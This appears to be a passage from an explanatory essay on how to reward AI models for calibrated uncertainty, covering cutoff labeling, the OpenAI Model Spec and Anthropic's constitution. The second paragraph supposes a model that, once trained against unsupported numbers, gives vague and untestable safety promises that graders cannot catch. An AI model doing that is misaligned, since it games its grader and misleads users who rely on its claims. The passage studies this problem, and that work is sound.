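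Labeling cutoffs as guesses is of little use if a model labels well-supported cutoffs almost as often as baseless ones. Suppose it calls 90% of its baseless cutoffs guesses, but also 80% of its well-supported ones. The label then multiplies the odds that a cutoff is baseless by only about 1.1, and users would be right to ignore it. A reward for labeling therefore has to penalize disclaimers on well-supported cutoffs such as 126 mg/dL.

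Training against unsupported numbers could also lead a model to make vague claims instead. A chatbot might stop giving 0.85 as the threshold and tell the programmer that she can safely merge articles "with high similarity". Such claims are harder for software to detect than numbers, and the programmer can't test them as she could test 0.85. A grader would have to penalize the unsupported promise of safety as well as the number.

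### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that favor calibrated answers. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. It also ranks right answers above no answer, and no answer above wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse an error is.

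The first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked answers more finely, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This is close to the proposed scheme but penalizes labeled guesses more, since a hedged wrong answer ranks below no answer. It also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which isn't true of a starting value for a new score.

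In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also warns against needless caveats and deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. This guidance covers both false confidence and some of the problems caused by overcorrecting for it, but doesn't specify how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

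Neither company's models consistently follow these guidelines when they don't know the answer. On the questions they did not get right in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so more often.
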